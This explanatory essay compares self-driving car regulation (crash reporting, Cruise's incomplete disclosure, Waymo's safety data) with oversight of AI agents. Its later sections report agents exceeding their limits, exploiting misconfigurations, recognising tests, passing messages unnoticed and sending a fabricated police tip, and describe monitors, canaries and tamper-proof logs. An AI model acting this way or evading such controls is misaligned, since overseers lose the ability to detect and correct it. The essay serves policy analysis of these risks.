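ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international edition of the standard, bases the levels on the role the design gives each party, which may differ from what that party actually does. A Level 2 car therefore doesn't become a Level 4 car when its driver falls asleep. Feng and colleagues' levels for AI agents have the same limitation. The driving levels also apply to features rather than whole vehicles, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, so one car can be Level 2 on the highway and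 Level 0 in town.

### A trip that leaves the operational design domain

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions (roads, speeds, weather) in which it is built to drive itself. A robotaxi's domain might cover city streets with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, in dry weather or light rain, but no freeways. If a burst water main closed the street mid-trip and police directed traffic onto a freeway ramp, following their directions would take the robotaxi outside its domain.

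The robotaxi should recognize that the freeway is outside its domain before it reaches the ramp, and look for a route on city streets. If there isn't one, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that leaves its passenger and everyone else in as little danger as possible. Parking on a side street would be much better than stopping in front of the ramp. A Level 3 car could ask its driver to take over, but a robotaxi's passenger may be in the back seat and unable to drive.

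A driverless car may be able to contact a remote assistant, an employee who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. The car's own system usually still steers and brakes, so this differs from driving the car by remote control. In November 2023, the chief executive of Cruise, then one of the two main US robotaxi companies, said that staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time on average. Remote assistance helps most when the car's system has detected that something is wrong, because a system that confidently misreads the scene may not contact anyone.

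There is still little agreement on how to regulate remote assistance. In October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, listed it as a possible topic for further international work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

A company can shrink the domain in which a car drives itself without changing the car. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, suspended its freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles. Construction zones are hard for automated cars because cones and workers can fill a familiar road overnight.

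Stopping can also endanger other people. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to keep driverless cars out of the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said emergency crews don't bring extra people to move the cars.

### Federal crash reports

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a company doesn't need NHTSA's approval of its driving software before putting it on the road. NHTSA looks for defects afterward and can force a recall. In 2021 it issued a Standing General Order requiring named companies to report crashes, so that it would find out about them quickly.

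The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which a Level 2 or automated driving system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The 30 seconds matter because a system might hand control back to the driver just before an impact. Companies have to report a crash within five days if:

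- someone died or went to the hospital;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed; or
- a truck towed a vehicle away, if the car had an automated driving system.

Companies must also report less serious crashes of automated vehicles each month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone. NHTSA is stricter about these vehicles because no driver is expected to supervise them. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

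The 2025 amendment loosened the rules somewhat by dropping the one-day deadline for the first report (Mayer Brown, 2025) and adding the damage threshold for minor crashes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA decided to keep this version for now and said it planned to write the order into permanent regulations. It expects about 5,400 new reports a year on automated vehicles and 3,700 on Level 2 cars.

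Those totals don't show which kind of car is safer. Companies have to report fewer kinds of crashes for Level 2 cars, and they don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them. The maker of a privately owned Level 2 car might not hear about a crash unless the owner complains.

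Some commenters on the order wanted NHTSA to collect mileage, near misses or independently verified reports. NHTSA declined, mainly because of the burden on companies. It regards the order as an early-warning system and can request more information when it investigates. This is a reasonable way to find defects that cause crashes, but a car that repeatedly does something dangerous without hitting anything won't appear in the reports.

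### Drivers who stopped watching

The clearest evidence about partial automation comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The agency opened the investigation in 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and reviewed 956 crashes before closing it in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA found that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those.

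Many of these drivers evidently weren't watching the road as they were supposed to. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added more warnings through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the update had also crashed.

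Companies other than Tesla also had weak safeguards. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, rated how well 14 partial automation systems kept drivers attentive. It rated 11 poor and only one acceptable.

A more capable Level 2 system might make this problem worse. A driver soon learns to watch a system that makes a mistake every ten miles, but may stop looking long before the mistake comes if the system makes one every 5,000 miles. Whether total crashes rise depends on how much the system improves driving between mistakes.

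### What Cruise left out

A company can detect a crash immediately and still fail to report important details. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. But its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

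The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor collision, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

Cruise staff already knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, they planned to rely on a video of the crash to show it. Internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and the staff did not point out the dragging. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left it out.

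California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

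The regulators did find out, and the consequences for Cruise were severe. But the regulators depended at first on the company's account of its own crash, and the federal order still relies on companies' own reports. NHTSA argues that requiring verification would delay reports it needs while the evidence is fresh. It checks the companies' reports against police reports, news stories and complaints, which works better for a crash on a city street than for one that few people saw.

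### California's permits and disengagement reports

California requires companies to get permission before they operate automated vehicles on public roads. Its DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deploying vehicles to the public, and a second state agency licenses paid passenger service. Because Cruise needed these permits, the DMV could take its driverless cars off the road within weeks, without first proving a defect.

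For about a decade, companies testing in California had to publish disengagement reports, which counted how often the automated system switched off or a test driver took over. Journalists and companies often used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The ranking was misleading because a company could improve its position by telling its test drivers to intervene less.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each test identical software for 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over near every school and records 100 disengagements. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely and records five. The second company looks 20 times better, but its test program is probably more dangerous. A company could also improve its figures by choosing empty suburban roads. The reports covered only testing, so they left out robotaxis operating under deployment permits.

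California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says that companies were reporting many routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The agency decided to ask instead about system failures that affect the driving and make a test driver take over. The new rules, approved in April 2026, also require mileage data and more information about collisions, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* adds that companies must report hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. These reports should reveal some problems before they cause a crash.

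The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. This gives it an option between doing nothing and suspending a permit, and in effect lets it shrink a vehicle's operational design domain.

Police had also struggled with traffic violations by cars with no driver to ticket. Since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. An officer who sees a robotaxi run a red light can create a record even if nobody gets hurt.

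### The UK and UN rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an authorized self-driving vehicle drives. A person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while the system is in control, though they may have to take over when the system signals them to. If nobody is in the driver's seat, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. To be authorized, a vehicle must be able to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers.

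The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. Companies commit a crime if they give false safety information or leave out important facts, and the penalties are higher if this contributes to a death or serious injury. Cruise's reporting is the kind of conduct this law covers. The main system isn't operating yet, as the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

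The UN's vehicle regulations forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. The forum added the same rules to two treaties. Under the older one, whose members include Japan, the UK and most of Europe, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted for the rules under the other treaty, which does not require members to recognize each other's approvals.

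The rules rely less on pass-or-fail driving tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The manufacturer has to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the other main requirements, including audited safety management, a data recorder in each vehicle and continuous monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. Manufacturers also have to report critical and significant occurrences, which include more than crashes.

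An October proposal from the European Commission would add a requirement to have an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. One bad software update can cause the same fault in thousands of cars on the same day, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

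| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. The reduction in injury crashes is especially large at intersections (96%) and smaller for rear-end crashes (48%), which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

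Waymo takes its own crashes from its federal reports and human drivers' crashes from police records. It weights the human crash rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are much more dangerous than others. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

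Waymo's analysis of its own product is more trustworthy because journals have published the method after peer review and Waymo publishes the data other researchers need to check it. The comparison is possible only because Waymo discloses its mileage, which NHTSA doesn't require.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on which drivers it is compared with. Its cars have similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo therefore has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so the results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver around them, but weaker evidence that they are safer than a careful and competent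 driver, the standard in the UK law.

The evidence about deaths alone is weaker still. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance.

### The school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus whose lights were flashing, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of those incidents came after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem.

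Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December, which meant changing their software again. The district continued to report violations, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

Waymo's crash statistics did not show that its cars were passing stopped school buses, because the cars hadn't hit any children. Waymo also didn't have to include the passes in its federal crash reports. Regulators learned about them from a bystander's video and from a school district with cameras on its buses. A car with this fault may pass stopped buses hundreds of times before a child steps out, so regulators who waited for the crash rate to rise could miss the fault until a child was hit.

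NHTSA now plans to test some of this behavior directly. According to Claims Journal, it wants to identify the "behavioral competencies" that automated vehicles must have, develop objective tests for them, and finalize the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in 2026 the agency withdrew its proposal for a voluntary program to evaluate automated vehicles. Until the new tests exist, the federal government will continue to rely mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls.

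## Does the driving precedent work for general-purpose AI agents?

Regulators can monitor robotaxis because the cars drive themselves only in stated conditions, their crashes are hard to miss, and people can compare the number of crashes with the number of miles driven. The cars also don't drive more carefully when someone is watching, and a known company is responsible for each one. How many of these features an AI agent shares depends mostly on its job.

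Three agents might all run on the same model. An online shop uses one to read complaints and refund orders of up to $200. A company gives the second a standing instruction to keep its servers healthy. A laboratory asks the third to find a better battery material, gives it a budget, internet access and rented computers, and lets it choose its own experiments.

| Condition | Robotaxi | Refund agent | Server agent | Research agent |
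|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Visible, countable harm | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Often not |
| Measure of exposure | Miles | Refunds | No good one | No good one |
| Doesn't react to monitoring | Yes | Probably, in practice | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Identified responsible company | Yes | Yes, but several share the work | Yes, but several share the work | Only if a known organization runs it |

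### Limits, harm and exposure

The shop can strictly limit its refund agent to reading orders, replying to customers and approving or refusing refunds, and its payment system can reject anything above $200. The server agent's owner can choose which machines it can access, but an agent with a command line can write new programs, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do on those machines. The research agent is useful because it may try something nobody thought of, so limits tight enough to make it predictable would make it much less useful.

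A wrong refund leaves a record in the shop's accounts, and someone can check a sample of refunds against the shop's policy. A server outage is also easy to notice, but if the server agent deletes the wrong backup, people may not notice until they need it. The research agent could contact outsiders without anyone at the laboratory finding out. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, describes a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that nobody detected for 72 days.

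Miles are a reasonable measure of exposure because one mile on a given street is much like the next. The number of refunds works about as well. For the server agent, an evaluator could count commands, hours or machines, but listing some files and deleting a database would each count as one command. There is also no obvious human record to compare the agent with, since nobody keeps the equivalent of police crash records for system administrators' mistakes.

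The choice of which runs to count can change the conclusion. Anthropic's incidents spanned six of 141,006 test runs, or 0.004%. If, hypothetically, only 500 of those runs had a working route to the internet, the rate among agents with an opportunity to get out would be 1.2%. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of 10 runs in 122 could instead lead people to overestimate the risk. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading it as a failure rate for commercial products, because the test conditions were deliberately permissive.

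### Monitoring and responsibility

A car's software won't recognize a test and behave better during it unless people program it to, as Volkswagen did to make its diesel cars pollute less during emissions tests. A language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, as GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have done. A clean record could therefore mean that an agent behaves well or that it hides its misbehavior.

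This probably matters little for the refund agent, which has few ways to do serious harm and can't alter the shop's accounts. It matters more for the server agent, which may have the password to the machine that stores the agent's logs.

Each of the three agents has an identifiable owner, but several companies may share responsibility for it. For the refund agent, the shop chose the $200 limit, a software firm may have built the agent, and an AI developer trained the model. When a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps and the customer has the logs of the accounts it used, according to the TechRadar article. An investigator would need both. If someone runs a research agent on a model with public weights, using servers rented under a false name, the investigator may have no company to ask.

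### The statistics of rare failures

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 such runs, an evaluator can say only that the agent probably fails less than 1% of the time. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a day could then still fail almost 100 times a day.

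Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo had driven about 275 million miles without human drivers by the middle of 2026.

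Agents can run in parallel, so time is less of a problem, but long runs are expensive. The table uses $168 per run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the AI Security Institute's hardened network.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $50,400 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $5 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | $504 million |

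The developer would probably have a newer model by the end of the largest test. Robotaxi companies also change their software, and Waymo's crash record combines many versions, which is reasonable if each version drives much like the last. But a new AI model may have abilities and tendencies that its predecessor lacked. The owner can also change how much harm a failure could do by giving the agent one more password.

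It is also doubtful that agents fail independently. Three hundred copies of a model may all behave well because the same firewall blocks them, so a single misconfiguration could let them all out.

Rare, very large harms are the biggest problem for the driving precedent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes a $50 mistake in 1% of its tasks and causes a $10 billion disaster in one task in ten million. The small mistakes cost an average of 50 cents per task and the disasters $1,000. A company that watched a million tasks would see about 10,000 small mistakes but have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, so it could easily conclude that the agent was cheap to insure.

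A single car crash rarely kills more than a few people, and regulators can learn something about deadly crashes from the much more common ones that injure someone. But if a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, the agent's record of wrong refunds is little help in predicting whether the same model would break into another company's computers. Evaluators need evidence from events that are closely related to the harm they fear but happen more often.

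### Operating limits and control incidents

In October 2026 three US agencies defined such an event in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies were NIST, the federal standards institute; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which protects civilian networks. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not superhuman systems. ITWeb reports that President Trump had ordered the government to make this change in terminology.

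A significant uninstructed action can count as a control incident even if the limit it breaches is only implicit and nobody is harmed. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

If the refund agent raised its own $200 limit to satisfy an angry customer, that would probably be a control incident. A payment would not count if a thief tricked the agent into making it by hiding instructions in a complaint, because the agencies treat an action directed by an attacker as instructed. The TechRadar article calls this exclusion a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to learn about a model's own tendencies, but the shop loses its money either way, and investigators may not know at first whether an attacker directed the agent.

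Several of the practices resemble an operational design domain. The agencies recommend giving each agent instructions that state its task and limits, allowing it only the access it needs, and restricting its network connections to an approved list. Written limits would have helped in the AI Security Institute's exercise, where nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". People who write safety rules for robotaxis don't expect the cars to look for ways around their restrictions. A robotaxi company mostly has to make sure its cars recognize the limits of their operating domain, while an agent's operator may also have to stop an agent that recognizes its limits and exceeds them.

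This difference affects the monitoring as well. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes practices that would be strange for cars:

- Operators should make sure agents can't reach the monitors or the logs.
- They should place "canaries", or decoys, where an agent will set off an alarm if it leaves its limits.
- They should treat the text that a monitor reads as a possible attack on the monitor.
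- After an incident in training, they should avoid reinforcing the behavior or making it harder to detect next time.

Operators should also shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agents could fail faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Software is usually easier to stop than a car in traffic, though stopping a database migration partway through may do more harm than never starting it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that isolating one computer may not be enough if the agent can still act through other services. Workshop participants also found that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently to similar conditions.

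Before restarting the agent, the operator should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Waymo's first school bus update did not meet this standard, since its cars kept passing stopped buses afterward.

The practices mainly concern training and testing. In May 2026, the US and four allied governments published separate guidance for agents in use. It recommends deploying agents incrementally and continually reassessing them, according to Edwards (2026) in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*. Robotaxi companies similarly expand city by city. The server agent's owner could let it read logs for a month, then restart programs, and later delete files. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would add an outside check on such limits.

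### Reporting duties for AI developers

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. New York's period starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California requires a report only when one definitely has, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

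The deadlines matter less than what counts as an incident. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists the events that developers must report under SB 53:

- death or injury from loss of control of a model;
- death or injury from unauthorized access to a model's weights;
- harm from a catastrophic risk; and
- a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone getting hurt or losing a lot of money. New York's version also requires it to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

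The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. To be reportable, it would have to qualify as deceptive subversion, and it's unclear whether agents that passed messages without OpenAI noticing were deceiving OpenAI in the sense the laws require. A developer might therefore not have to report the best-known control incident so far, whereas NHTSA requires a report if an automated car needs a tow truck.

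Lawmakers could fix this. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could get past other organizations' security, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three, including loss of control, don't require any harm, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

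A short reporting deadline doesn't help until someone notices the incident. If the false police tip had been reportable under SB 53, Anthropic would have had until day 87 to report it, because the 15 days would have started when the company discovered it on day 72. A model that can tell when it is being monitored could delay discovery even longer.

Outsiders will also learn less from these reports than from car crash reports. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports with some details removed, while California and New York keep AI incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The reports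 would be more useful if they also included the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Public incident databases

Public databases have the same gap. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, while OpenAI alone had disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside sites. In the TechRadar article, the Mitiga executive counts about 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that the true number is over 80.

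These figures don't necessarily conflict, since one incident may include dozens of cases, but nobody could use them to tell whether agents are getting safer. A rising count could come from worse behavior, more agents or more honest reporting by companies.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. Eurasia Review argues that this monitor can't replace a technical record of failures in private tests, and proposes a common form for reporting control incidents and near-misses. Each report would state the agent's task and tools, what it did beyond them, how people detected and stopped it, whether it affected outsiders, and under what conditions it resumed work. The report would also separate what the agent did from guesses about what it intended. This would make individual cases much easier to compare, even without a failure rate.

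### Automated trading

In stock trading, too, software acts faster than people can supervise it. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers to apply pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange. The broker's system must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes.

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and orders sent to that server triggered an old function that kept buying and selling. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades, averaging about 100 shares each, and left Knight with billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

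Knight Capital's staff had received 97 automated emails that mentioned an error before the market opened, but the company hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the other seven servers. The SEC found that Knight didn't have adequate controls to stop the orders and fined it $12 million.

Knight's software did an ordinary job far too many times, with access to a great deal of money. It had no dangerous skill. Knight needed an automatic limit on the total across all orders. A limit on the size of each order wouldn't have helped much because the average trade was so small, and a report within 72 hours would have come too late.

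The shop can easily copy this by capping refunds at $200 each and $5,000 a day. The server agent's owner can limit how many files it deletes in an hour and keep deleted files for a month. The laboratory can cap its research agent's spending and the number of computers it rents, but no number measures how harmful a message to a stranger is. Trading orders also arrive in a standard format at a few gateways, where a simple program can check them. A gateway can record everything the research agent sends to the internet, but it can't as easily filter out what is harmful.

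A cap also makes the statistics much more useful. After 300,000 independent refunds without a mistake, the shop can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000. Since no refund can exceed $200, the expected loss is at most about a fifth of a cent per refund. If a single failure could cost $10 billion, the expected loss could be up to $100,000 per run, even with the same record.

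### The case that the precedent misleads

Regulators of self-driving cars learn a lot from crashes, which is tolerable because each crash is visible and harms few people. But an agent's first serious failure might be irreversible. A regulator who copied this approach could collect thousands of reports of mistaken refunds and deleted files, see the error rate fall every year, and conclude that agents were becoming safer, even if the same models were getting better at attacking computer systems and avoiding monitors.

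A track record is also less informative for a general-purpose model. Waymo's record in Phoenix helps predict how its cars will drive in the next city, because the task is the same. An agent's year of handling refunds well is very little help in predicting how a research agent will behave, even if both run on the same model. Classifying agents by level of autonomy may also mislead people into thinking a low level means low danger.

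People who take this view would keep pre-release tests of dangerous capabilities, strong containment, limits on access, caps on total losses and logs that agents can't alter. They would still want reports of control incidents and near-misses to learn what can go wrong, but they wouldn't accept a low incident rate as a reason to weaken safeguards.

### The case for using part of it

A defender of the precedent can apply it to agents that do bounded jobs without claiming that a research agent is like a car. Many agents do such jobs, and only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study seemed irreversible. Companies can describe these jobs in advance, count the failures and limit the damage from each. That evidence is worth using even though it can't settle the question of catastrophe.

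Driving regulators also don't depend entirely on crash rates, and they can act without hundreds of millions of miles of data. They responded to the school bus problem before a car had hit a child, and California can suspend a company's permits or restrict where and how fast its cars drive.

A defender would therefore keep declared limits for each deployment, gradual expansion, and mandatory reports that include near-misses and the amount of use. They would also let regulators narrow an agent's permissions, order a faulty version out of service, and punish incomplete reports. Most of these tools are compatible with the critics' list. The two sides differ mainly on whether an agent with a good record should get more freedom.

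If the shop wants to raise its refund limit from $200 to $2,000 after a good year, a defender would probably agree, provided the daily cap stays at $5,000. A critic could reply that the higher limit will attract more determined fraudsters, whom the old record doesn't cover. The shop should therefore watch the first few weeks closely, but it can afford the losses if the critic is right. The laboratory can't run the same experiment with its research agent if the result could be an attack on a hospital. Before giving the agent more access, it would need evidence about what the agent can do and how well its containment holds.
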